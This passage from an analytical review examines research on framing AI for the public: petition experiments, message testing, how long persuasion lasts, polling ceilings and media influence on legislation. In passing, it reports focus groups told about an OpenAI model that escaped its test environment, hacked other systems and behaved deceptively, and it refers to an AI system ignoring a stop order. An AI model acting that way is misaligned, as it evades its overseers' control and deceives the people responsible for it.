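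The paper's title says that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential". The optimistic and balanced statements did reduce it, but the pessimistic one did not. Perhaps the optimistic statement reassured people and the balanced one gave them reasons to hesitate. The drop came mainly from people who had no clear opinion beforehand, which fits both explanations. All three politicians also promised to act, so some readers may have felt that somebody was already dealing with the problem. The pessimistic statement could have worried its readers enough to cancel out that feeling. Testing the same forecasts without the promises would help show whether the promises contributed to the drop.

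### From willing to sign to signing

Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they were willing to sign, but only 320 people, about 3%, did so on Change.org. That is roughly one in fifteen of those who said they would. The true rate of follow-through may be somewhat higher, because the polling company did not allow the researchers to show the link straight after the question.

Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to statements, so the table shows effects on intentions. If one in fifteen willing people signs, a fall of 3 percentage points in willingness means about two fewer signatures per 1,000 readers. The loss could be smaller, since people put off by a short text were probably the least committed.

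The researchers also calculate that, at the rate they observed, 6.8 million Americans would sign. This is very optimistic, because most Americans will never take a paid survey that ends with a link to a petition. In a follow-up survey of 2,991 of the respondents, half said they had become politically active on the subject or planned to, but mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues, which may matter but isn't visible to legislators.

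### Did the statements bring people together?

Battiston and colleagues also conclude that political messages about AI make people less polarised. Their index is:

polarisation = 4 × (share who are optimistic) × (share who are pessimistic)

The index is 4 times the optimistic share times the pessimistic share, so it equals 1 if half the people are on each side and 0 if one side is empty. Before reading anything, about 16% of those with an opinion were optimistic about AI and jobs and 52% were pessimistic, which gives 4 × 0.16 × 0.52 = 0.33. Of the people who signed on Change.org, 12% chose the optimistic petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 52% the balanced one, so the index was 4 × 0.12 × 0.36 = 0.17, about half as high.

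But the two figures measure different things. A person can expect AI to destroy jobs and still prefer a petition for a balanced policy, so the index can fall without anyone changing their mind. Comparing the statements is more informative, and the results are mixed. Relative to the control group, the index fell by 0.095 after the balanced statement and by 0.037 after the optimistic one, but rose by 0.013 after the pessimistic one.

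The index also does not account for political parties, and the partisan gap in the United States has grown since the experiment. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest figures, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

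### Why parties avoid the subject

AI and automation barely appeared in the Facebook posts and election programmes that Battiston and colleagues examined. They think parties have good reasons to avoid the subject. Populist parties benefit from issues that split the public, but messages about AI seem to push people towards the middle. Centre-left and centre-right parties cannot rely on their usual remedies, because the messages don't raise support for redistribution or regulating large technology companies. And nobody yet knows who will gain or lose from AI, so parties don't know which voters to appeal to.

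The last reason is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The argument about remedies conflicts with the paper's results, in which all three statements slightly raised support for redistribution. Among respondents who passed an attention check, the increase was just under 3 points. The results also suggest that a pessimistic politician could increase demand for intervention by almost 7 points without making people less willing to sign.

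A simpler explanation is that politicians ignore AI because voters rank it low. Voters may also rank it low because they hear less about issues that candidates don't campaign on. Neither American party had clearly claimed the issue by 2026. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a September poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle it. The public has started to divide along party lines with little direction from the parties, so the parties will probably start to see a benefit in campaigning on AI.

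### Jobs and children first, extinction last

If most people won't act, campaigners need to know which message comes closest to persuading them. Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors tried to find out in the Centre for Future Generations paper, published in November 2025. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk. One works for the agency Blue State and one for the Centre, a think tank that advises on technology policy. They describe themselves as people moved to action by early warnings of mortal danger, so they had no obvious reason to want such warnings to fail. But their findings support the kind of campaign they recommend.

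A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 was designed to find which of 18 messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling.

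This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Suppose 100 people see the same four messages and choose as follows.

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +0.25 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
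| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

This method improves on a rating scale by making people choose. However, the scores always add up to zero, so at least one message must score below average even if every message is excellent.

Suppose a separate experiment with a control group measured how each message changed the share of people willing to write to their representative. The jobs message might raise it by 12 percentage points, children by 11, weapons by 7 and extinction by 5. Or the changes might be +1, 0, −4 and −6. The gaps between the messages are the same in both cases, so people could make the same choices in a MaxDiff test and produce the same table. But the extinction message makes people more willing to write in the first case and less willing in the second, where even the jobs message has little effect. MaxDiff cannot distinguish the two cases because it has no control group that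 answers without seeing any messages.

In the real test, jobs scored highest and children second. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores. Weapons did moderately well, and existential risk scored lowest overall. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six.

Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written sentence could pull down the average. The mental health theme did poorly largely because of one message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero. The existential-risk messages may also have been weaker than they could have been.

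The test also relied on people to predict their own behaviour, and the Change.org petitions suggest that such predictions can be unreliable. Focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw political action as a response to the risk to their own employment. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore be better at getting attention than at getting people to write letters.

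### Do people avoid thinking about extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the low score. People avoid reminders of death. They underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid AI progress seem unrealistic. And they engage less with information they cannot relate to themselves, an idea based on the "self-reference effect" in memory research.

None of these explanations fits the results particularly well. A story about a child's suicide is also a reminder of death, yet the paper treats such stories as highly effective. Poor intuition about exponential growth could make people doubt that a catastrophe is near, but it would also make them doubt forecasts of rapid job losses. People over 65 responded most strongly to the jobs and children messages, though most of them have no job to lose. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, too, the pessimistic statement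 about work raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points among people over 65. With so many subgroups, that result could be due to chance, but it hardly supports the idea that people act mainly on threats to themselves. Older people may be thinking of their grandchildren, as Trippenbach and colleagues suggest.

They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. A simpler explanation is that many people found an AI catastrophe hard to believe. If so, the score for AI catastrophe should rise when the danger becomes more credible, whereas a fear of death would not go away.

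### Searches after the chatbot suicide reports

Their other evidence comes from Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when scientists and executives published their warning, but remained rare. The AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more when the press reported deaths linked to chatbots. Searches for "AI regulation" also rose from almost nothing after one such report in August 2025, about a 16-year-old in California.

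Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a concrete tragedy can create demand for regulation when abstract warnings cannot. The timing is consistent with this, but two earlier reports, in April 2023 and October 2024, also increased searches about suicide without a comparable rise in searches for regulation. Something else must have differed in August 2025, perhaps the amount of coverage, the lawsuit that followed, or other news about AI laws.

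The search terms also don't measure each concern equally well. People type "AI suicide" to find a particular news story, while a person worried about extinction might search for a book, a film or a scientist's name. Google's published figures are relative, so a line close to zero on a shared chart can still represent many searches. A search for "AI regulation" could come from a frightened parent, a student or a lobbyist.

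Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about immediate harms will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. A law passed because of suicides linked to chatbots could require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help with more dangerous systems. They compare this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy combined into environmental policy. But they admit that politicians might stop at age limits or parental controls. These measures would satisfy many angry people and leave campaigners with less public pressure to use.

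### From warnings to an incident

In the summer of 2026, the message-testing firm Engagious tried an approach that starts with immediate harms and then moves on to catastrophe. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part.

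In the July script, the case for worrying about catastrophic risks was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, risks that had sounded speculative in July now seemed real, including to conservatives.

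This fits the idea that disbelief had been the main obstacle. In the weighted-sum model, the story probably changed a value as well as a weight. People learned that a system had already done something they had thought impossible, so a safety law seemed likely to prevent more harm. Cacciatore and colleagues would call that persuasion by new information, with some justification. The result also suggests that the existential-threat version of the Halden story would work better if it opened with the ignored stop order instead of a quotation from a worried executive.

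Fear of catastrophe was not necessary for support, however. In July, participants backed six specific measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks:

- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- a "kill switch" for emergencies
- stronger export controls on chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

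Conservatives preferred these measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. Some conservative men objected that nothing would restrain China, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

Focus groups are good for learning how people reason and which words confuse them, but they cannot show how common a reaction is. Engagious does not report how many people took part. Participants also hear one another, so one confident speaker can influence the whole group. Besides the incident, the script also changed between July and August. The new version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it called AI dehumanising instead of claiming that it makes people "dumber". A survey experiment could isolate the effect of the incident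 by randomly assigning readers to see the same text with or without it.

Campaigners cannot choose when such incidents happen, and an example can become less persuasive if the company fixes the problem or the details turn out less alarming. Opponents can use real events too, such as AI helping to cure a disease. The optimistic script did badly in these groups, but it relied largely on sweeping promises about health, food and the economy, which made it more like the July warnings than the August incident.

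### Does the 2025 ranking still hold?

The MaxDiff test took place before the incident and the other events of 2026, and existential risk has since become a more familiar worry. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Trippenbach and colleagues that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the subject.

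*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* adds a little evidence from March 2026. Among attendees of a Harvard discussion who had known little about the subject, 60% gave a higher probability of catastrophe afterward and none gave a lower one, though the attendees were self-selected.

None of this shows that extinction now motivates people more than jobs do. Quinnipiac also found that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself as a threat. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans are concerned about jobs and want to slow AI development but not stop it. Concern about immediate harms could have grown at least as much as concern about extinction. In that case, a new MaxDiff test would rank the 18 messages in the same order, even if all of them had become more persuasive.

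The ranking probably still holds, at least for jobs, because the cost of living dominates American politics and people can easily connect it with losing work. The test never supported the stronger conclusion that existential risk cannot engage the public, and that conclusion looks weaker now. A useful new study would give one group a message about jobs, another a message about extinction and a third a message about a real incident, then compare how many people in each group and in a control group wrote to their representative.

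## How long framing effects last and how much room they have

A story that makes someone willing to write to her representative could lose its effect within days. Nearly all the experiments on AI frames gave people texts they were expected to read and measured their opinions within minutes. Newspaper readers skip articles, forget them and come across opposing ones, and many already have firm views.

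Framing effects in politics tend to be smaller in more realistic experiments. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were small when people saw competing frames.

### Decay over days and weeks

The best recent evidence on decay comes from experiments in which a chatbot tried to change people's minds, mostly about subjects other than AI. The results vary a lot. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with AI moved opinion by 12.9 percentage points at first, but only 1.9 points when the researchers asked again later. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Another experiment in the paper compared AI with professional canvassers who asked for donations to Save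 the Children. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Effects decayed much more slowly in a side experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla. Participants discussed social media with a chatbot that gave either a positive or a balanced view of it. The positive version made their opinions 0.168 standard deviations more favourable, and 60% of that effect (0.101) remained three weeks later.

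*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) is less conclusive. In its British experiment, a role-playing exercise with a chatbot immediately increased support for refugees. Two weeks later, none of the chatbot exercises had a statistically significant effect on how participants saw refugees, although an exploratory analysis found that role-play had some effect on support. Only 521 people, divided among five groups, answered the follow-up, so the follow-up could easily have missed a modest effect.

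If an effect fades at a steady rate, its size after t weeks is:

effect after t weeks = first effect × 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the half-life, the time it takes for half the effect to disappear. The social media result implies a half-life of about four weeks. At that rate, if a story raised support for AI licensing by 5 points, 2.5 points of that increase would remain after four weeks and about 0.6 after twelve. Most legislatures would need much longer than twelve weeks to pass a law.

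Real framing effects may fade less regularly. In the weighted-sum model, the extra weight a reader gives to a consideration should fade as she stops thinking about the story, but she may remember a new fact that changed the value she assigns to a consideration. A report that an AI system ignored a stop order might therefore have a more lasting effect than an article that only emphasizes familiar worries.

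### Competing frames

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested how people respond to frames from both sides of a debate. Competition changed the effects of framing but did not eliminate them. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people saw it. Ten unconvincing articles about a race with China might therefore change opinion less than one convincing article about a dangerous AI system.

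According to Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), Chong and Druckman later found that when people receive competing messages at different times, they usually give more weight to the more recent one, because earlier arguments come to mind less easily.

Suppose a safety story raises support for licensing by 5 points, a race story lowers it by 5, and both effects have a half-life of four weeks. If people read both on the same day, the effects cancel out. If they read the race story four weeks after the safety story, support is then 2.5 points below where it started (+2.5 − 5). In the opposite order, it is 2.5 points above. A pollster could therefore find a 5-point difference between two towns whose residents had read the same articles in a different order.

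By contrast, when Druckman and colleagues let participants in a health care policy experiment choose what to read, the participants kept the opinion they had formed after the first frame and rejected later ones. The first frame had about as much influence as it did when the researchers repeated it several times, probably because people looked for information that supported what they already thought.

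People choose much of the AI news they read, but many have little reason to look for it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters that ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for an organisation launched by Alex Bores, a failed congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. People who follow AI closely may keep the first frame they accepted, while everyone else may be influenced mainly by the last one they saw. This is a guess based on research about other issues.

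People's choices about what to read also limit how far a frame can spread. If a story moves its readers by 5 points but only a tenth of voters read it, opinion across the electorate moves by half a point.

### What people already believe

Readers' existing opinions about regulation probably affect how they respond to a story. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. They used a Bayesian network, a statistical map of how answers to different questions depend on one another. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political leaning and on whether people considered the European Union's planned rules adequate. Whether people had heard of those rules depended mainly on their interest in AI and on whether they had looked for information about it.

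A reader who thinks the rules are too strict may see a story about a dangerous system as an exception, while one who thinks they are too weak may see it as proof that they are. The survey can't confirm this, because people who want more laws for other reasons may then call the existing ones inadequate. Optimists and neutral readers responded in opposite ways to Arntz and colleagues' reassuring text about jobs, which is better evidence that existing beliefs matter.

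### Little room at the top

A frame can't win over people who already agree with it, and by autumn 2026 large majorities of Americans supported some form of AI safety rules. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September. The table combines that poll's results with a Quinnipiac University Poll published the same month and further AP-NORC figures from an Associated Press article by Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders.

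| Poll | View | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Guardrails for AI are important | 91% (74% "very") |
| Quinnipiac | Companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% |
| AP-NORC | Keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for government | About 80% |
| Quinnipiac | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% (38% "very") |
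| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| AP-NORC | Promoting innovation should be a high priority for government | About 50% |
| AP-NORC | Competing with China should be a high priority for government | Slightly under 50% |

Suppose a story wins over one in ten of the people who do not yet support a measure:

gain = 0.10 × (100% − current support)

A story that persuades a tenth of the people who don't already support a policy adds 5 points if support is 50%, but only 1.5 points if support is 85%. The gain at 85% may be even smaller, because the remaining opponents are probably harder to persuade than the average person. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 9% opposed safety standards and about 5% gave no opinion.

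The ceiling is less severe if we assume that the story shifts everyone's underlying attitude by 0.2 standard deviations and that attitudes follow a bell curve. Support then rises from 50% to about 58%, or from 85% to about 89%. Under either assumption, an experiment that finds no increase in support for a very popular measure is weak evidence that the frame doesn't work.

The ceiling limits only how far framing can raise support. If a story puts off one in ten supporters of a measure, support falls by 8.5 points from a starting level of 85%, but by 5 points from 50%. Opponents of safety rules therefore have more people to win over than campaigners for the rules do. Many supporters may also never have considered the drawbacks, since the survey questions mention few of them, and support is usually lower when respondents have to weigh safety against the race with China.

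Opinion also has more room to move on how strict the rules should be. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News found the same preference for slowing AI development over stopping it. A frightening story might move people from "slow down" to "stop" without changing the total share who want less speed. It could also turn "somewhat concerned" into "very concerned", which a headline figure of 73% would not show. The room to move also differs by party, since 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

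### Choosing between kinds of regulation

Researchers can get around the ceiling by making people choose between policies. Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg did this with a conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026). Respondents compare packages of randomly combined features, so the researchers can estimate how much each feature affects their choices.

In a December 2025 survey, 14,239 adults in seven countries each saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both.

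The table shows how many percentage points more often people chose a proposal when it had the first feature instead of the second. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | +9.3* | −2.6* | +4.6* |
| China | +1.3 | +10.5* | −4.0* |
| Germany | +21.0* | +5.7* | +4.2* |
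| India | +3.0 | +1.6 | +5.4* |
| South Africa | +14.2* | −3.0 | +7.0* |
| United Kingdom | +22.2* | +5.2* | +3.4* |
| United States | +16.8* | +2.8* | +0.4 |
| All seven | +12.5* | +2.9* | +2.9* |

The preference for safety was about four times as large as either of the others. The results for China and India fall just short of statistical significance, so Lundgren and Tallberg's claim that people in all seven countries prioritised safety is too strong. Those two results become significant without the survey weights, which correct for groups under-represented in the sample.

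These figures understate how often people chose safety over another aim, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, the figures imply that respondents across the seven countries chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time, and Americans about 65%. Both shares are far below the 86% of Americans who support safety standards. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but framing probably has more room to affect which policy people choose than whether they want AI to be safe.

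The experiment does not show whether descriptions of AI's risks and benefits change these preferences, because everyone read the same short text describing both before each set of choices. The workplace text, for instance, mentioned productivity and growth as well as lost jobs. A test of framing would need to randomly assign some people to read only about the risks and others only about the benefits. People who already saw AI as risky did prefer safety more strongly, but this correlation does not show that seeing AI as risky caused the preference.

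The three subjects appeared in random order, and the preference for safety hardly depended on that order. But the preference for government over firms was 4.0 points stronger on the second subject than on the first, and 2.9 points stronger on the third than on the first. Since this preference averaged only 2.9 points across all three subjects, it must have been close to zero (roughly 0.6 points) on the first. Reading about other uses of AI may have made people trust companies less, or they may have understood the task better by then. In either case, opinion about who should regulate AI looks easier to influence than the preference for safety.

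### The sample a small effect requires

If real framing effects are only a few points, many experiments are too small to find them. An experiment's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

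Here p₁ is support in the control group and p₂ is support among readers. The 7.85 comes from requiring 80% power at the usual 5% significance threshold.

Suppose half of the control group supports licensing and a story raises support to 53%:

n = 7.85 × (0.2500 + 0.2491) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,350

The experiment needs about 8,700 people to compare a single story with a control group. Comparing four stories with the control group would take almost 22,000. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting an effect a third as large takes nine times as many people.

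| People in each group | Smallest effect with 80% power, if opinion is evenly split |
|---|---|
| 500 | 8.9 points |
| 1,000 | 6.3 points |
| 2,000 | 4.4 points |
| 4,350 | 3.0 points |
| 39,000 | 1.0 point |

Researchers need fewer participants if they measure opinions both before and after the experiment, or combine several questions into one score. But many experiments on AI frames had only a few hundred people in each group, and several null results, including Hou and colleagues' test of human-like wording, don't rule out small effects.

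Low power also makes significant results likely to overestimate the true effect. With 500 people in each group and a true effect of 3 points, an experiment has only about a 16% chance of a significant result. The estimate has to be at least 6.2 points to be significant, more than double the true effect. If journals and news reports favour significant findings, published effects from small experiments will tend to be too large.

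Framing effects are harder to detect when support is already high, because fewer people are left to persuade. If a story wins over one in ten non-supporters, a study would need about 1,560 people per group to detect the effect when support starts at 50%, but about 8,500 when it starts at 85%.

### Whether small effects add up

Small effects could still matter if they accumulate. A reader who sees a story about AI every week for years gets far more exposure than anyone in an experiment. But decay limits how much can build up:

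largest total effect = weekly effect ÷ (1 − share that survives each week)

If each week's coverage moves opinion by 1 point and that effect has a half-life of four weeks, 84% of it remains after a week, so the total can never exceed about 6 points (1 ÷ 0.16). If only half remains after a week, the limit is 2 points. Both figures assume that all the coverage pushes opinion in the same direction.

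Velez and colleagues tested repeated persuasion on a different policy, universal basic income. They built a chatbot similar to commercial ones and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's existing view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and some had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

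Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point and the conversation 21. Weekly surveys during the experiment showed no sign of an effect building up.

This is partly because people rarely received the message. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. But more exposure did not seem to help. People whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings for the subject received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest openings, but they did not change their minds any more. The messages were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212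 in the open conversation.

The 1-point and 21-point estimates are hard to compare directly. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, before any of it had faded. If it faded as much as the effects of the AI conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, about 3 of the 21 points would remain. If it faded as much as the effect in Velez and colleagues' own social media experiment, about 13 would remain after three weeks. The 1-point estimate is also uncertain, with a margin of error from −1.6 to +3.7 points. The true effect on that question would have had to be about 3.8 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The effect on the more precise three-question index was just large enough to detect.

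The effect of covert persuasion also seemed to fade. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose chatbot had an opening to discuss basic income within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week. Velez and colleagues warn that these groups may differ in other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

The open conversation also moved initial supporters of basic income more than initial opponents (0.42 versus 0.22 standard deviations). This fits the idea that support is easier to weaken than to build, although basic income is much less popular than AI safety standards.

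Editors can put AI on the front page every day, without waiting for an opening as a chatbot might. News coverage also includes real events, which may persuade people more than a passing remark does. The experiment is a reason not to multiply a one-day effect by the number of articles a person reads, but because of these differences it doesn't rule out slow change through the news.

In September 2026, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March despite a wave of warnings about rogue AI agents before the September poll. The warnings may have had no effect on this question, their effect may have faded, or equally strong messages about AI's benefits may have offset it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, record what they read about AI and randomly vary some of it.

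## What reaches lawmakers

A member of a state insurance committee who reads that Halden's system refused valid claims might call a hearing the same week, without waiting for public opinion to change. But it would be hard to show that the article caused the hearing, because she or a colleague may have given the reporter the story.

### Frames that politicians supply

Suppose a minister decides in March to restrict chatbots for children. Her staff brief reporters in April, newspapers interview worried parents in May, and parliament passes the law in July. The coverage came before the law and framed the problem in the same way, but the law might have passed without it. This is reverse causation, because the planned policy produced the coverage. An outside event, such as a child's death, can also prompt both the coverage and the law. Companies complicate this further because they often make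 the same argument to journalists and legislators.

Knowing which came first doesn't solve the problem. *The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation* (2018) describes framing as a causal precursor to federal legislation, on the strength of Granger tests. Such a test checks whether earlier news helps to predict legislation once earlier legislation is taken into account. In its simplest form:

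legislationₜ = a + b · legislationₜ₋₁ + c · newsₜ₋₁

News passes the test if c reliably differs from zero. The coverage that the minister's staff arranged could pass too. The paper also measures news by how much outlets publish, which is closer to agenda-setting than to framing.

News coverage of AI and lawmakers' messages about it seem to influence each other. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared weekly counts of AI articles in *The New York Times* with AI messages on Twitter from Congress and the public between 2017 and 2019. A rise of one standard deviation in the newspaper's coverage was associated with 13% more messages from Congress that week, and a similar rise in messages from Congress was associated with 8.5% more articles. Congress averaged fewer than seven AI messages a week, so 13% is less than one extra message. Schiff warns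 that some other event could have affected both the coverage and the messages.

The public's messages predicted those from Congress somewhat better (22%), but people who tweet with the hashtag #AI are not typical voters. The link was also clear only for AI in general and for its economic promise, not for ethics or competition with China. Over the three years, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI messages to about half, but only from about 5% to 8% of the public's. Congress's interest in ethics probably came from somewhere else, perhaps the press or the experts and lobbyists who talk to both.

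*Bottom Up?*, a study of more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021, found that state legislators consistently respond to debates among members of Congress, as well as to the public in their own states.

### The Olympics and a batch of emails

One way around reverse causation is to find something that changes coverage but has no other connection with policy. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg used the Olympic Games for this purpose in a study of 5,212 natural disasters abroad between 1968 and 2002. American television news covered about 10% of the disasters, and the US government's disaster office sent relief to 19%.

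In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day as a school shooting near Atlanta. American television networks ignored the storm, and its victims got no US relief. A similar storm a year earlier struck when there was less competing news. The networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid.

Two storms prove little, but Eisensee and Strömberg found the same pattern across the whole sample. Disasters that happened during the Olympics, or at other times of heavy news, were less likely to receive relief, even after accounting for the number of people killed and affected. The Games don't make an earthquake less serious, so the likeliest explanation is that they push it off the news. The logic of the estimate is:

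effect of coverage = (change in the chance of relief) ÷ (change in the chance of coverage)

In an invented example, the Games cut a disaster's chance of coverage from 10% to 7% and its chance of relief from 20% to 18%. Coverage would then raise the chance of relief by about 67 percentage points (0.02 ÷ 0.03) for disasters whose coverage depends on other news.

This is strong evidence that news can change what a government does. But an ambassador could declare a disaster alone, and until 2002 the declaration initially released at most $25,000. A licensing law is harder to pass because it needs a majority in a legislature, and companies have months to oppose it. The study also tests the effect of whether a story appears, not how journalists frame it.

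*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports an experiment in which researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021. Some offices got a story, some got expert information, and a control group got only background on the think tank. The emails also varied the frame, stressing either technological competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff (2024) explain in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that one story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

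Stories increased engagement by 34% compared with the control group, and expert information increased it by 28%. Engagement meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. If 3% of offices would have responded to the background email, a 34% increase would bring that to about 4%. The two frames did equally well in 2021, regardless of party. The experiment shows that a story can get a legislator's attention, but it did not measure votes or bills.

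### What parliaments propose about AI and work

Parliamentary speeches show which remedies politicians are willing to discuss, and so where the Overton window may lie. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Of the 19,411 that contained words related to AI and automation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 5,317 as being about work. Its classifications closely matched a human coder's (κ = 0.95), though less closely on a set of deliberately difficult cases (κ = 0.68).

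The model also recorded whether each speech described AI as a threat or an opportunity for work, and which responses the speech proposed. The table shows each response's share of all responses mentioned.

| Response | Share of mentions | Most common topic within it |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Growth and national investment (39.1%) |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Copyright, creative work and media (36.1%) |
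| Training | 20.6% | Retraining employees (45.6%) |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support and safety nets (64.0%) |

Robot taxes count as regulation here, and basic income counts as compensation. The shares come from a small debate. Speeches about AI and work rose from about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to about 0.6% in early 2026.

More than half of what politicians said about threats concerned lost jobs and income, so the problem described by the replacement frame has reached parliaments. But politicians rarely discussed income support, one of the obvious remedies. Chueri and Törnberg suggest this may be because AI has not yet produced a large, stable group of losers for parties to represent. Politicians can also defend unemployment benefits without mentioning AI, and the search would miss those statements.

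Parties differed more in how they described AI and work than in how much they discussed the subject. Around nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear diagnosis presented AI as a threat, and the radical left mainly called for regulation. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunity in 80% to 86% of such speeches and mostly wanted investment. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally but leaned towards investment, while greens were evenly split between investment and regulation.

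Radical-right politicians seem to have relied on their existing language of national strength and competition when talking about AI. This is surprising because earlier research links exposure to automation with support for their parties. If voters' fears determined how parties frame AI, these politicians should have talked much more about threats to workers.

Chueri and Törnberg found that politicians tended to propose regulation in speeches that described AI as a threat, and overwhelmingly proposed investment in those that described it as an opportunity. This looks like Entman's link between diagnosis and remedy, but the policy preference could also come first, since a politician who already wants subsidies has a good reason to call AI an opportunity. Governing parties were more positive than opposition parties, which may reflect their responsibility for the economy. The study measured speeches,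 not laws, and did not compare them with news coverage.

Older surveys found American local officials similarly reluctant about compensation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Across both surveys, 76% thought retraining would be beneficial, but only 24% thought the same of universal basic income.

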